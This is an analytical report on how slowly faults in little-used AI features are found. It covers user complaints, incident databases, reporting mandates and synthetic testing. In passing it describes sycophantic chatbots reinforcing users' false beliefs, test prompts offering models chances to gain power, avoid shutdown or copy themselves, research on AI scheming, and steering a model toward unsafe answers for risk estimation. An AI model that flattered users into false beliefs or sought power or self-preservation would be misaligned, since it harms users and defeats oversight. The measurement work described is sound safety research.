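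Reporting drug side effects is only loosely comparable to reporting chatbot problems. Health professionals file most side-effect reports, and they know far more about drugs than a typical user knows about AI. On the other hand, pressing a button takes much less effort than completing a medical form. Patients' reasons for not reporting are probably more relevant to chatbot users. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not recognize a side effect, or did not know that they could report it or how. In six, they assumed that only safe drugs reach the market, or that doctors already knew about any serious reaction. A user of a well-known company's chatbot could easily make similar assumptions.

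### Why one report is not enough

Suppose that 1 percent of harmful interactions lead to a report. Nobody has measured the actual rate for AI features. The table applies the 1 percent figure to the large and small features from the earlier examples, where 1 interaction in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Large feature | Small feature |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful interactions per day | 1,000 | 0.1 |
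| Reports per day | 10 | 0.001 |
| Average wait for the first report | 2.4 hours | 1,000 days |
| Average wait for the second | 4.8 hours | 2,000 days |

The small feature gets one report about every three years. As with random review, the expected number of harmful interactions before the first report is the same in both features, here 100. If users instead reported 6 percent of harmful interactions, in line with the median reporting rate for drug side effects, the small feature's first report would still take an average of 167 days.

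A fault that draws ten reports within a day in the large feature draws only one in the small feature. That report could describe a real fault, but the user could also have misunderstood the answer, provoked it on purpose or made it up. Trying to reproduce the problem may not settle the question, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the fault appears once in 10,000 attempts, an employee who tries 20 times has a 0.2 percent chance of seeing it. The employee might then understandably, but wrongly, close the report as a user error.

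A second, similar complaint from a stranger makes user error a much less likely explanation, but only if someone remembers the first complaint. Suppose support staff connect two complaints only if they arrive within 90 days of each other. After one report about the small feature, the chance of another within 90 days is 8.6 percent, and the average wait for such a pair is about 35 years. Filing complaints by feature and keeping them indefinitely would cut the average wait to the 2,000 days in the table and cost almost nothing. This happened by accident on Microsoft's forum, when other users added their own experiences to the thread about Sydney.

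### Harms that users do not recognize

Some harms produce no complaints because the user is pleased with the answer. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering AI's answers 9 percent higher in quality than a less flattering one's. The result was the same whether they judged hypothetical exchanges or talked with the AI themselves.

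Ratings from real users are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and compared thumbs ratings across more than 500,000 interactions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. In one group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

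Users who had acted against their own values or judgment gave ratings well below average, and they often said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately wished they hadn't. User feedback can therefore reveal harms that users come to regret, but users may give high ratings to conversations that fed a delusion. (The ratings apply to whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, so they don't show how satisfied users are in general.) A company that ranked its features by user ratings might put one that flatters its users near the top.

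Confident errors are also hard for users to report. Nam and colleagues note that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject is the least able to spot the mistake, and may never connect a bad result months later with the chatbot's advice. Manipulation is similarly hard to report because it works best on people who don't notice it.

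Some people who recognize a harm are less likely than others to report it. Costa and colleagues' review included three studies that found a link between education and reporting, and in all three, less educated patients reported less. Single studies found less reporting among people in rural areas and people with lower incomes, while the evidence on age was mixed. If a small feature mainly serves such a group, a reporting rate of 1 percent may be too optimistic. At a quarter of that rate, the small feature would get its first report after 11 years.

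### Looking for patterns across reports

With enough reports, statistics can show that a fault mainly harms one group, even if most of the people harmed don't report it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a group files more than its share of reports. The groups can be defined by age, sex or anything else that a report records, so a company could treat the users of each feature as a group.

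Whoever runs the test must know each group's share of all users and choose a factor, β, for how much over-representation would be worrying. If a group makes up 5 percent of users and β is 2, the test checks whether it files more than 10 percent of the reports.

The test updates a score for every group after each report. A report from a member of a group raises that group's score, and a report from anyone else lowers it or leaves it unchanged. When a score crosses a threshold, the test flags the group.

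In the version that Dai and colleagues found most useful, the score works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the group is over-represented. If the group is not over-represented, the gambler is unlikely ever to win a large amount, so a high enough score is good evidence that it is. Staff can therefore check the score after every report without raising the overall risk of a false alarm above the level they chose. The threshold rises with the number of groups to offset the extra false alarms that come from testing more of them.

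A group may be flagged only because its members report harm more readily than others. To account for this, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If the flagged group's ratio is at most b times the average, its rate of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's rate of harm is at least 40 percent above average. This step requires an assumption about how people report harm, because b cannot be determined from the reports alone.

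The assumption protects against over-reporting but not under-reporting. If a group suffers harm at three times the average rate but is only a third as likely to report it, the group will file exactly its expected share of reports, and the test will show nothing unusual.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, three versions of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 in February or March 2021, after 34, 61 and 69 reports. They would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. Regulators authorized a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 that same month. The result is impressive, although the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

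Detection was harder in the other example, which used real data on US mortgage applications from 2019 and simulated complaints from rejected applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Harm meant being rejected despite a healthy level of debt relative to income. The average number of reports before the first alarm ranged from 60 to many thousands, depending on β, the version of the test and who chose to complain. Under the most demanding settings, one version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials. The drawback of the fastest version was that it sometimes flagged groups whose true rate of harm was, on average, only 5 percent above normal.

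If two groups are harmed to the same degree, the test tends to detect harm to the larger one first. In the mortgage example, Dai and colleagues also left out groups with less than 0.1 percent of applicants. A feature that handles 1,000 of a company's 10 million daily interactions accounts for 0.01 percent of them, a tenth of that cutoff.

In the gambling version, a single report can raise a group's score by at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If a company tested 1,000 features with the 10 percent false-alarm risk used in both examples, the threshold would be about 9.2. A feature would need at least 14 reports before the test could flag it. At one report every 1,000 days, that would take 38 years. An employee who read the complaints would have good reason to investigate after the second or third.

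### Collecting reports on purpose

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose permanent systems for collecting reports of bad experiences with AI products. Anyone affected by a particular product could submit a report. The system would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger a response, such as withdrawing an update. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

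One argument is that social media already reveals when many users share a complaint, but only for faults that make good posts. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was one of these, and likes and reposts quickly showed that many people had noticed it. Many serious faults affect only a small share of users and wouldn't make a popular post.

Complaints can reveal a pattern only if someone looks at them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint in its public database to the company concerned, which must respond, but the bureau does not analyze the complaints itself. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in them. By contrast, officials monitor the US vaccine database for side effects that appear unusually often.

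The proposal's supporters acknowledge its weaknesses. Reports may be biased or dishonest, and people may not know that they can file them. A company that runs its own reporting system can ignore the results or keep them secret, while an outside group may run out of money. The approach also depends on wide use, which small features lack.

Problems in small features might be easier to detect when a customer collects the reports. One of the proposal's examples is a hospital that gathers complaints from doctors and patients about an AI tool for writing up appointments. The hospital could notice that the tool keeps making mistakes about pregnancy complications and warn its maternity staff. A hospital can also ask every doctor who uses the tool about problems, instead of relying on the few who volunteer a complaint.

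### Whether companies should have to report

Governments can also require companies to report incidents. According to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI by November 2025. Experience in other industries suggests that mandates can work. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, a US database on the safety of medical products, come from manufacturers that are required to submit them. A study found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

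The main objection to reporting mandates for little-used features is that a company can't report a fault it hasn't noticed. Mandates also usually cover only serious harm. If Microsoft had been subject to one in 2022, it might not have had to report that Sydney was rude to someone in India. Rules that require companies to accept complaints address the problem earlier. China's rules require providers to set up channels for user reports, and California's law creates a public hotline.

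Mandates can also backfire. If the reporting threshold is too low, regulators receive more reports than they can use. If it is vague, companies can argue that a problem falls outside it, as US carmakers did when they denied that problems were safety defects. One of them later recalled vehicles for those problems. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would make a rare fault even harder to trace.

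The usual model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details from the reports, which the aviation regulator generally can't use to punish anyone. A similar system for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that competing AI developers would be more willing to take part. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because each kind misses incidents when used alone.

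Voluntary systems can collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. This advantage matters especially for small features. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, the small feature would have 30 near misses a day, and if users reported 1 percent of them, the company would get a report about every three days instead of every three years. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because people have less reason to report something that didn't harm them, and nobody knows whether the ratio holds for AI.

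## What journalists, outside researchers and incident databases find

A journalist or researcher who examines a feature can find a fault that no user has reported, and may need only one convincing example to show it. But few outsiders have a reason to examine a feature that hardly anyone uses.

### What brings someone to a small feature

An event elsewhere often gives people a reason to look, as it did with Sydney and Meta's old profiles. Something similar happens in aviation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research on US airlines in which accidents helped predict later voluntary safety reports. An accident may prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have let pass.

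A tip can take the place of such an event, but it has to come from an employee or one of the feature's few users. A systematic audit needs neither an event nor a tip, but auditors tend to choose well-known products. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten major chatbots repeated stories from a Russian propaganda network 33 percent of the time. The security study of agent skills is an exception, because it deliberately left out the most popular listings. Its researchers could choose from a public marketplace, but companies seldom publish a list of their regional tests and small integrations, so anyone who wanted to audit those would first have to learn that they existed.

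Outsiders also need access to find faults, though sometimes very little. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses. Anyone with an account could chat with Meta's profiles. But Sydney was available in only a few countries, and an assistant built for one hospital may be open only to its staff. Gomez and colleagues conclude that for most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early signs, and that developers have the least incentive to report them.

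A screenshot alone proves little, because anyone can edit one or crop out the instructions that produced the answer. A reporter can ask for the full transcript, try to reproduce the answer, look for other people with the same experience and ask the company for confirmation. Reproducing the answer works well for a fault that appears every time, but the reporter will probably not see a rare one. The story then depends on the company or on other witnesses, and a little-used feature has few of them. Gupta's transcript from Sydney became easier to believe once many people had seen similar answers from Bing. Before Bing's launch, a reporter would have had much less to compare it with.

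### Which failures make the news

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database, with biases that multiply from stage to stage. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and must recognize it as an AI failure. A record of it must survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

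If an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, the incident has a good chance of getting through all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. The victims can't afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the model goes out of use before anyone identifies the pattern.

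Databases that rely on the media also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products have very many users, so its high count may partly reflect more harm as well as more coverage, and the counts alone can't separate the two.

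News coverage can depend more on an incident's novelty than on how often such incidents happen. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, suggests that individual AI incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Journalists would then have little reason to report a familiar kind of fault in a feature that few people use.

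An AI system with few users can still attract scrutiny if it provides a public service. The AI Incident Database has an entry for an automated phone line at Washington state's Department of Licensing, which reportedly failed to provide service in Spanish to callers who asked for it. The group affected was small by the standards of a commercial chatbot, but a licensing department has to serve everyone, and its callers can't go to a competitor. Reporters can also often use public-records laws to request records of what an agency knew. A private company's chatbot with the same number of users would probably attract much less scrutiny.

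Slow harms rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence and subtle persuasion as harms that incident databases probably undercount. Every case in the study came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none includes a child's own account. The researchers did not record which source each incident came from, so even this large collection cannot show who usually finds AI failures first.

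### How the databases fill up

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, anonymously if they wish. Editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. In October 2025, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, mostly news articles. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618.

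The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news automatically, is about ten times as large, with about 17,000 incidents and hazards listed in mid-September 2026. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent examples included a bank executive's warning about job cuts and US plans for combat drones, so the total is a poor guide to how many faults people have discovered. One entry combines the German wiki, the break-in at Hugging Face and a copyright lawsuit. It is dated 4 September, which matches the press coverage but is more than three months after the agents' first known posts on the wiki.

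Editors' choices about where to search also affect incident counts. In the August edition of *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor at the AI Incident Database, describes adding 148 incidents from May to July. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo had led him to search the local press and work backward in time. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than 2 million people. Many other small countries would probably have a similar number of incidents in the database if an editor searched their newspapers as carefully. In his May roundup, which covers 109 new incidents, Atherton describes similar searches in the Balkans and calls the record a fraction of what happens.

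Incidents can enter the database years after they happen. That August batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, nearly five years earlier. The person arrested presumably knew at once that something was wrong, so the delay was in recording the incident, not in detecting it. A search of the database for recent failures will therefore miss many that editors have yet to add.

Estimates of harm based on incident databases can depend heavily on what companies disclose. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They estimated two such conversations from the entries for 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 from those for 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from three entries that combine many cases, one of which draws on user numbers that OpenAI published. Without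 such disclosures, the same search would have produced a much lower estimate. The operator of a little-used feature is much less likely to publish comparable figures.

Even where the facts are public, people disagree about how serious an incident was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents across ten kinds of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone using these databases to compare how much harm widely used and little-used features cause before detection therefore faces uncertain severity ratings as well as missing cases.

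Some researchers have tried to find incidents without relying on news coverage. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes using open-source intelligence, the systematic search of publicly available material, to find cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims. Newspapers have little reason to cover such cases because they are often technical and cause no deaths. This method could also help with little-used features, but only if a user has posted publicly about what happened.

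### Testing the news record against crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check how well a news-based database reflects actual incidents. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these records with the AI Incident Database.

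Public-health agencies often must act on incomplete case counts, so they classify an outbreak by phase. Abraham and colleagues defined six phases for AI harms, from no evidence of occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They applied the same rules separately to the database's incidents and to California's collision reports, then checked how often the two phases matched each month.

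The phases matched in 15.3 percent of 85 months, or 13 of them. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent, or about eight. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 0 means no improvement over chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the news-based record was almost useless for identifying the phase. (The period the study gives, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74 months, and the study does not explain the difference.)

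Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incidents, while California had collisions in every month. Late reporting explains little of the disagreement. The database's self-driving incidents were reported an average of 170 days late, but shifting the two series against each other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. The records also differ in scope, as the database included Tesla crashes, in which a human was supervising, and some incidents outside California. A comparison limited to the same vehicles in the same state might have shown closer agreement.

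Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can still learn a lot from the database. By reading the articles behind the entries, they identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads and its competitor Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in October 2023. Two of these events matched important changes in the collision record. They deliberately avoided company safety reports, but they already knew how the events had turned out. Their argument would be more convincing if experts could identify such changes as they happened.

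The mileage figures show why incident counts should be compared with usage. The monthly number of incidents in the database was nearly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, though the drop was small enough to be chance. Few AI products have a public equivalent of miles driven. If a database contains one incident from a small chatbot and 50 from a large one, nobody can tell which is more dangerous without knowing how much people used each. Crashes also happen on public streets, often in front of witnesses, so a news-based record of harmful private conversations is unlikely to be more complete than one of crashes.

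### When a known incident gets no response

Discovering an incident achieves little if the rules for responding to incidents then exclude it. Gomez and colleagues drew up eight escalation criteria from AI laws and from practice in fields such as public health and finance, then tested whether ten documented incidents would have triggered international coordination under them. Five would have, two would have produced a lower-level alert, and three would have been excluded. One of the excluded cases was an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria require AI to be a cause of the harm, and in this case it was only a possible means of detecting the danger.

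The exercise exposed several weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models. Most of their triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may see a model help someone with a chemical weapon and never learn what that person did next.

The rules also apply to each incident separately. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, below the 4 that the criteria require. Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents that share a cause, but only within a set time window, so two reports about a little-used feature could be left ungrouped if they arrive years apart.

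Numerical thresholds can exclude features with few users. California's thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot with 300 regular users could severely harm 40 of them and meet neither. EU rules for technology failures in finance set thresholds of more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, so 31 of the 300 users would be enough to meet the percentage threshold. Other parts of the AI Act have no numerical threshold, and a developer can't easily test its logs for an "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights.

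Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, may continue at a low level across a large population for years. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and escalating when the rate of harm changes abnormally. This could work well for ChatGPT, but a small feature produces too few cases to establish a normal rate.

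All ten incidents were already public, so the exercise tested the response to known cases, not how likely an incident is to be discovered. Gomez and colleagues considered including the time an incident took to detect as a criterion, but excluded it because it describes the monitoring system rather than the incident. A fault that stayed hidden for two years therefore gets no extra weight for the delay, although the delay may be the best evidence that similar faults are still hidden.

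### The faults nobody has found yet

Lists of known cases leave out undiscovered faults, including many of those that take longest to detect. Suppose that many features develop faults on the same day and that the time to detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 months. A researcher who collects the known cases 12 months later would find about 39% of the faults, with an average detection time of about 5.5 months.

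After 12 months, 1 − e^(−12/24), or 39 percent, of the faults have been found. Only these are on the list, so every fault on it took less than 12 months to find. For a true mean latency of θ and a cutoff after T months, the mean latency of the faults found so far is θ − T/(e^(T/θ) − 1). Here that is 5.5 months, less than a quarter of the true mean of 24 months.

The table keeps the 12-month cutoff and changes the true mean.

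| True mean latency | Share found within 12 months | Mean latency of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | almost 100% | 1.0 month |
| 6 months | 86% | 4.1 months |
| 24 months | 39% | 5.5 months |
| 120 months | 10% | 5.9 months |

However slow detection is, the average detection delay among known cases cannot exceed 6 months, half the time since the faults began. A researcher who compared the popular features in the first row with the little-used ones in the last would find that the little-used features had delays six times as long, when the true delays are 120 times as long.

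Statisticians can correct for missing cases in several ways, each of which needs different data. Survival analysis can include faults that are still hidden if the researcher knows how many there are, for example because someone later tested every feature. With an exponential distribution, the estimated mean delay is the total time that all faults have gone undetected, divided by the number found. For 1,000 faults, the 393 found contribute about 2,160 months and the 607 still hidden contribute about 7,280, so dividing the sum by 393 gives the correct mean of 24 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimator also accounts for hidden faults and doesn't assume an exponential distribution, but it can't describe delays longer than the period observed.

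If nobody knows how many faults are hidden, a truncation model can use the known cases alone. It calculates how likely each observed delay is, given that the fault was discovered before the cutoff. This requires the cutoff date and the dates when each fault began and was discovered. It also requires many cases, because the last two rows of the table are so similar. Distinguishing a mean delay of 24 months from one of 120 would take roughly 300 dated cases, but only two little-used public features, Sydney and Meta's profiles, have reasonably good dates.

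Abraham and colleagues use a third method, nowcasting, which estimates from past reporting delays how many recent incidents have yet to appear. It works only if reporting is nearly complete for some earlier period, and it cannot count incidents that nobody will ever report.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two independent searches. If one search finds 40 faults, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12, or 100. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor would be a poor pair for this method because both depend on the news. They will probably share the faults that get wide coverage, and both will miss those that get none, so the estimate would be too low.

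The main obstacle to all of these methods is missing data. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the main fields in the AI Incident Database include the dates when the incident happened, when each report was published and when someone submitted it. They do not include when the company recognized the problem or how much traffic the feature had.

When a company finds a fault in a small feature within a day and quietly fixes it, the public usually never hears about it, whereas a 15-month delay is more newsworthy. Known cases therefore leave out the quickest discoveries as well as the slowest. Without data from inside companies, it is impossible to say exactly how far these two biases offset each other.

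### How cybersecurity measures the delay

Cybersecurity firms can partly separate these groups because clients hire them to investigate break-ins that never become public. They measure dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and detection. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The affected organization found the first evidence itself in 52 percent of cases, an outside party informed it in 34 percent, and the attacker did so in 14 percent.

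CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that the median time to detect an intrusion was nine days when organizations found it themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from outside. Internal monitoring may not explain the difference, since the intrusions that organizations miss may be harder to detect. But the gap suggests that a list made up only of cases found by outsiders would exaggerate the typical delay. Public lists of AI incidents may have this problem, and no equivalent figures exist for AI faults that companies find themselves.

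Some delays can also be extremely long even when the median is short. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted an average of 393 days. The attackers put it on network equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, and an AI feature outside its company's standard logging is in a similar position. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which is one of the quickest ways intrusions are discovered, and AI faults have no equivalent.

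Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they also leave out the longest delays. Investigators who find an old intrusion may be unable to date it, because many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. An AI company that deleted a small feature's conversations after 90 days would have the same difficulty dating a fault that began two years earlier.

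## Testing features directly instead of waiting for traffic

An operator can look for a fault without waiting for users to run into it, by sending the feature synthetic probes. For a chatbot, this takes four steps:

1. Choose prompts that resemble what the feature's users ask, and add some that target known risks.
2. Send them through the live feature, with its real instructions, files and tools.
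3. Grade the answers, usually with an AI judge first and then a person for anything it flags.
4. Repeat the test whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

Testing only the underlying model would be simpler, but it would miss every mistake in the feature's own instructions and tools.

By the rule of three, an operator needs about 30,000 representative probes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of a 1-in-10,000 failure. A feature with 1,000 interactions a day takes a month to reach that number, but an operator who sends ten probes a second can finish in 50 minutes.

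Grading the answers takes longer. If the fault is present, 30,000 probes produce about three harmful answers, and a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers adds about 300 false alarms. But an operator can resend a flagged prompt thousands of times to see whether the failure recurs, which is much harder with a vague complaint from a user.

Asking each question only once can miss most of the harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave a single answer, built from the most likely token at each step. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests.

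Tests can also cause harm if the feature's tools are live. A test of a payment assistant might send real money, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a model doing practice tasks on real web pages. The operator can substitute a dummy payment tool, but the test will then miss any fault in the real one.

Probe results should stay separate from real traffic. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, the workbook chapter that recommends artificial traffic for small services, warns that successful probes can hide errors that only real users encounter. For example, if a feature fails in 1 percent of its 1,000 daily interactions, adding 9,000 successful probes lowers the combined failure rate to 0.1 percent.

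A company with 1,000 features would need 30 million probes to test them all this thoroughly after each model update. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer probes.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers can fit a line to the top scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after launch.

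Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth riskiest fails 1 time in 10,000 and the riskiest fails 1 time in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so making the sample ten times as large multiplies the exponent by three quarters. Two more tenfold increases give exponents of −2.25 and about −1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore fail about 1 time in 50, even though asking each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have produced no failures.

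The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates because they can lead a company to launch.

How much testing this saves depends on how the operator measures elicitation probabilities. An operator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence in a single pass. But a model can express the same harmful instructions in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also tried drawing at least 100 answers to each prompt. Testing 1,000 prompts this way takes at least 100,000 answers, more than the 30,000 probes it was meant to replace. The method is therefore most useful for forecasting much larger deployments, or when the operator can stop sampling early from prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

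One of their experiments varied the system prompt instead of the user's question, which resembles testing many small features. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities. They then gave a model each system prompt along with multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used at most 1,000 of these prompts to forecast what share of all 100,000 would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer.

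These forecasts were poor, typically off by a factor of about 11, but the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does with real tools. Still, a company could test 100 of its features this way and estimate how bad the worst of the other 900 is likely to be, though it would not learn which feature that was.

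### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling makes failures common during the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model, draw answers from it and give each harmful answer a weight. The weight is the probability of that answer in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. If p(x) and q(x) are those two probabilities, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated failure rate from k answers is

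(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

For example, suppose half of the unsafe model's answers are harmful, and the unsafe model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

To make the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes pushes it toward unsafe answers. A strong push produces more failures, but they may be ones the original model would almost never produce. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or let the original finish an answer that the unsafe version began. They try different settings on a small share of the prompts and keep the one that best matches the original model's harmful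 answers.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 answers drawn by importance sampling generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 answers drawn by ordinary sampling. The researchers report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 answers can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested innocent but leading questions that might produce flattery or invented facts. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest failures.

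However, the 500 answers measure the risk of only one prompt, so an operator needs 500,000 answers to cover 1,000 prompts. If a fault occurs only when users mention a particular medicine, the method can't find it unless one of the prompts mentions that medicine. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The firm that trained the model has them, but a company that rents the model to build a small feature usually doesn't.

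Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a forecast for untested prompts. They used 30 percent of 7,725 rewritten requests to accurately predict the worst risk in the rest. But the set contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so most of the untested prompts were variants of tested ones. Real users' prompts are likely to be harder to predict.

### Searching for examples of a chosen failure

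A failure rate measures how common a fault is, but engineers also need to see examples to fix it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of building a sampler, a program that generates responses showing a chosen behavior. The responses should be ones the original model might realistically give, in roughly the same proportions.

To measure this, the researchers had a small model generate a billion responses to 20 real user prompts, which gave them genuine examples for comparison. They chose 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behavior such as swearing or switching to Chinese. The behaviors' natural frequency ranged from about 1 in 10 responses to 1 in 100,000.

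In one of the methods that use less compute, another AI model writes many system prompts to provoke the behavior. The model under test gives 16 responses with each prompt, and software marks those that show the behavior. The method then ranks the prompts by how plausible the marked responses would be without the prompt, and selects the highest-ranked one that produces the behavior at least 10 percent of the time. Another method, which uses more compute, finds examples of the behavior by ordinary sampling and trains a copy of the model on them.

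No method was realistic and also used little compute. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training on genuine examples took about a million runs to match them, but it kept improving after that.

One task was to find responses that swore while explaining what "get sandbagged" means, which the model did about once in 18,000 attempts. After 3.7 million runs, the trained copy gave a believable definition with a swear word. A system prompt selected after 19,000 runs produced an insult unrelated to the question, and a version that altered the model's internal activity produced near gibberish. But 3.7 million ordinary responses would have included about 200 genuine examples. A sampler that takes that many runs is worthwhile only for someone who needs many more examples than that.

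The results also raise doubts about how widely the savings from importance sampling apply. Less realistic samplers gave less accurate estimates of the failure rate, and Angell and colleagues' technique of altering the model's internal activity worked badly for some behaviors. The benchmark mostly used one very small model and responses of at most 50 tokens, but the methods did even worse on two behaviors in longer responses, one of them direct encouragement of suicide.

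All of these samplers need someone to name the behavior in advance and supply a way to recognize it. They can show what a suspected fault looks like in a little-used feature, but they won't reveal a fault that nobody has thought of.

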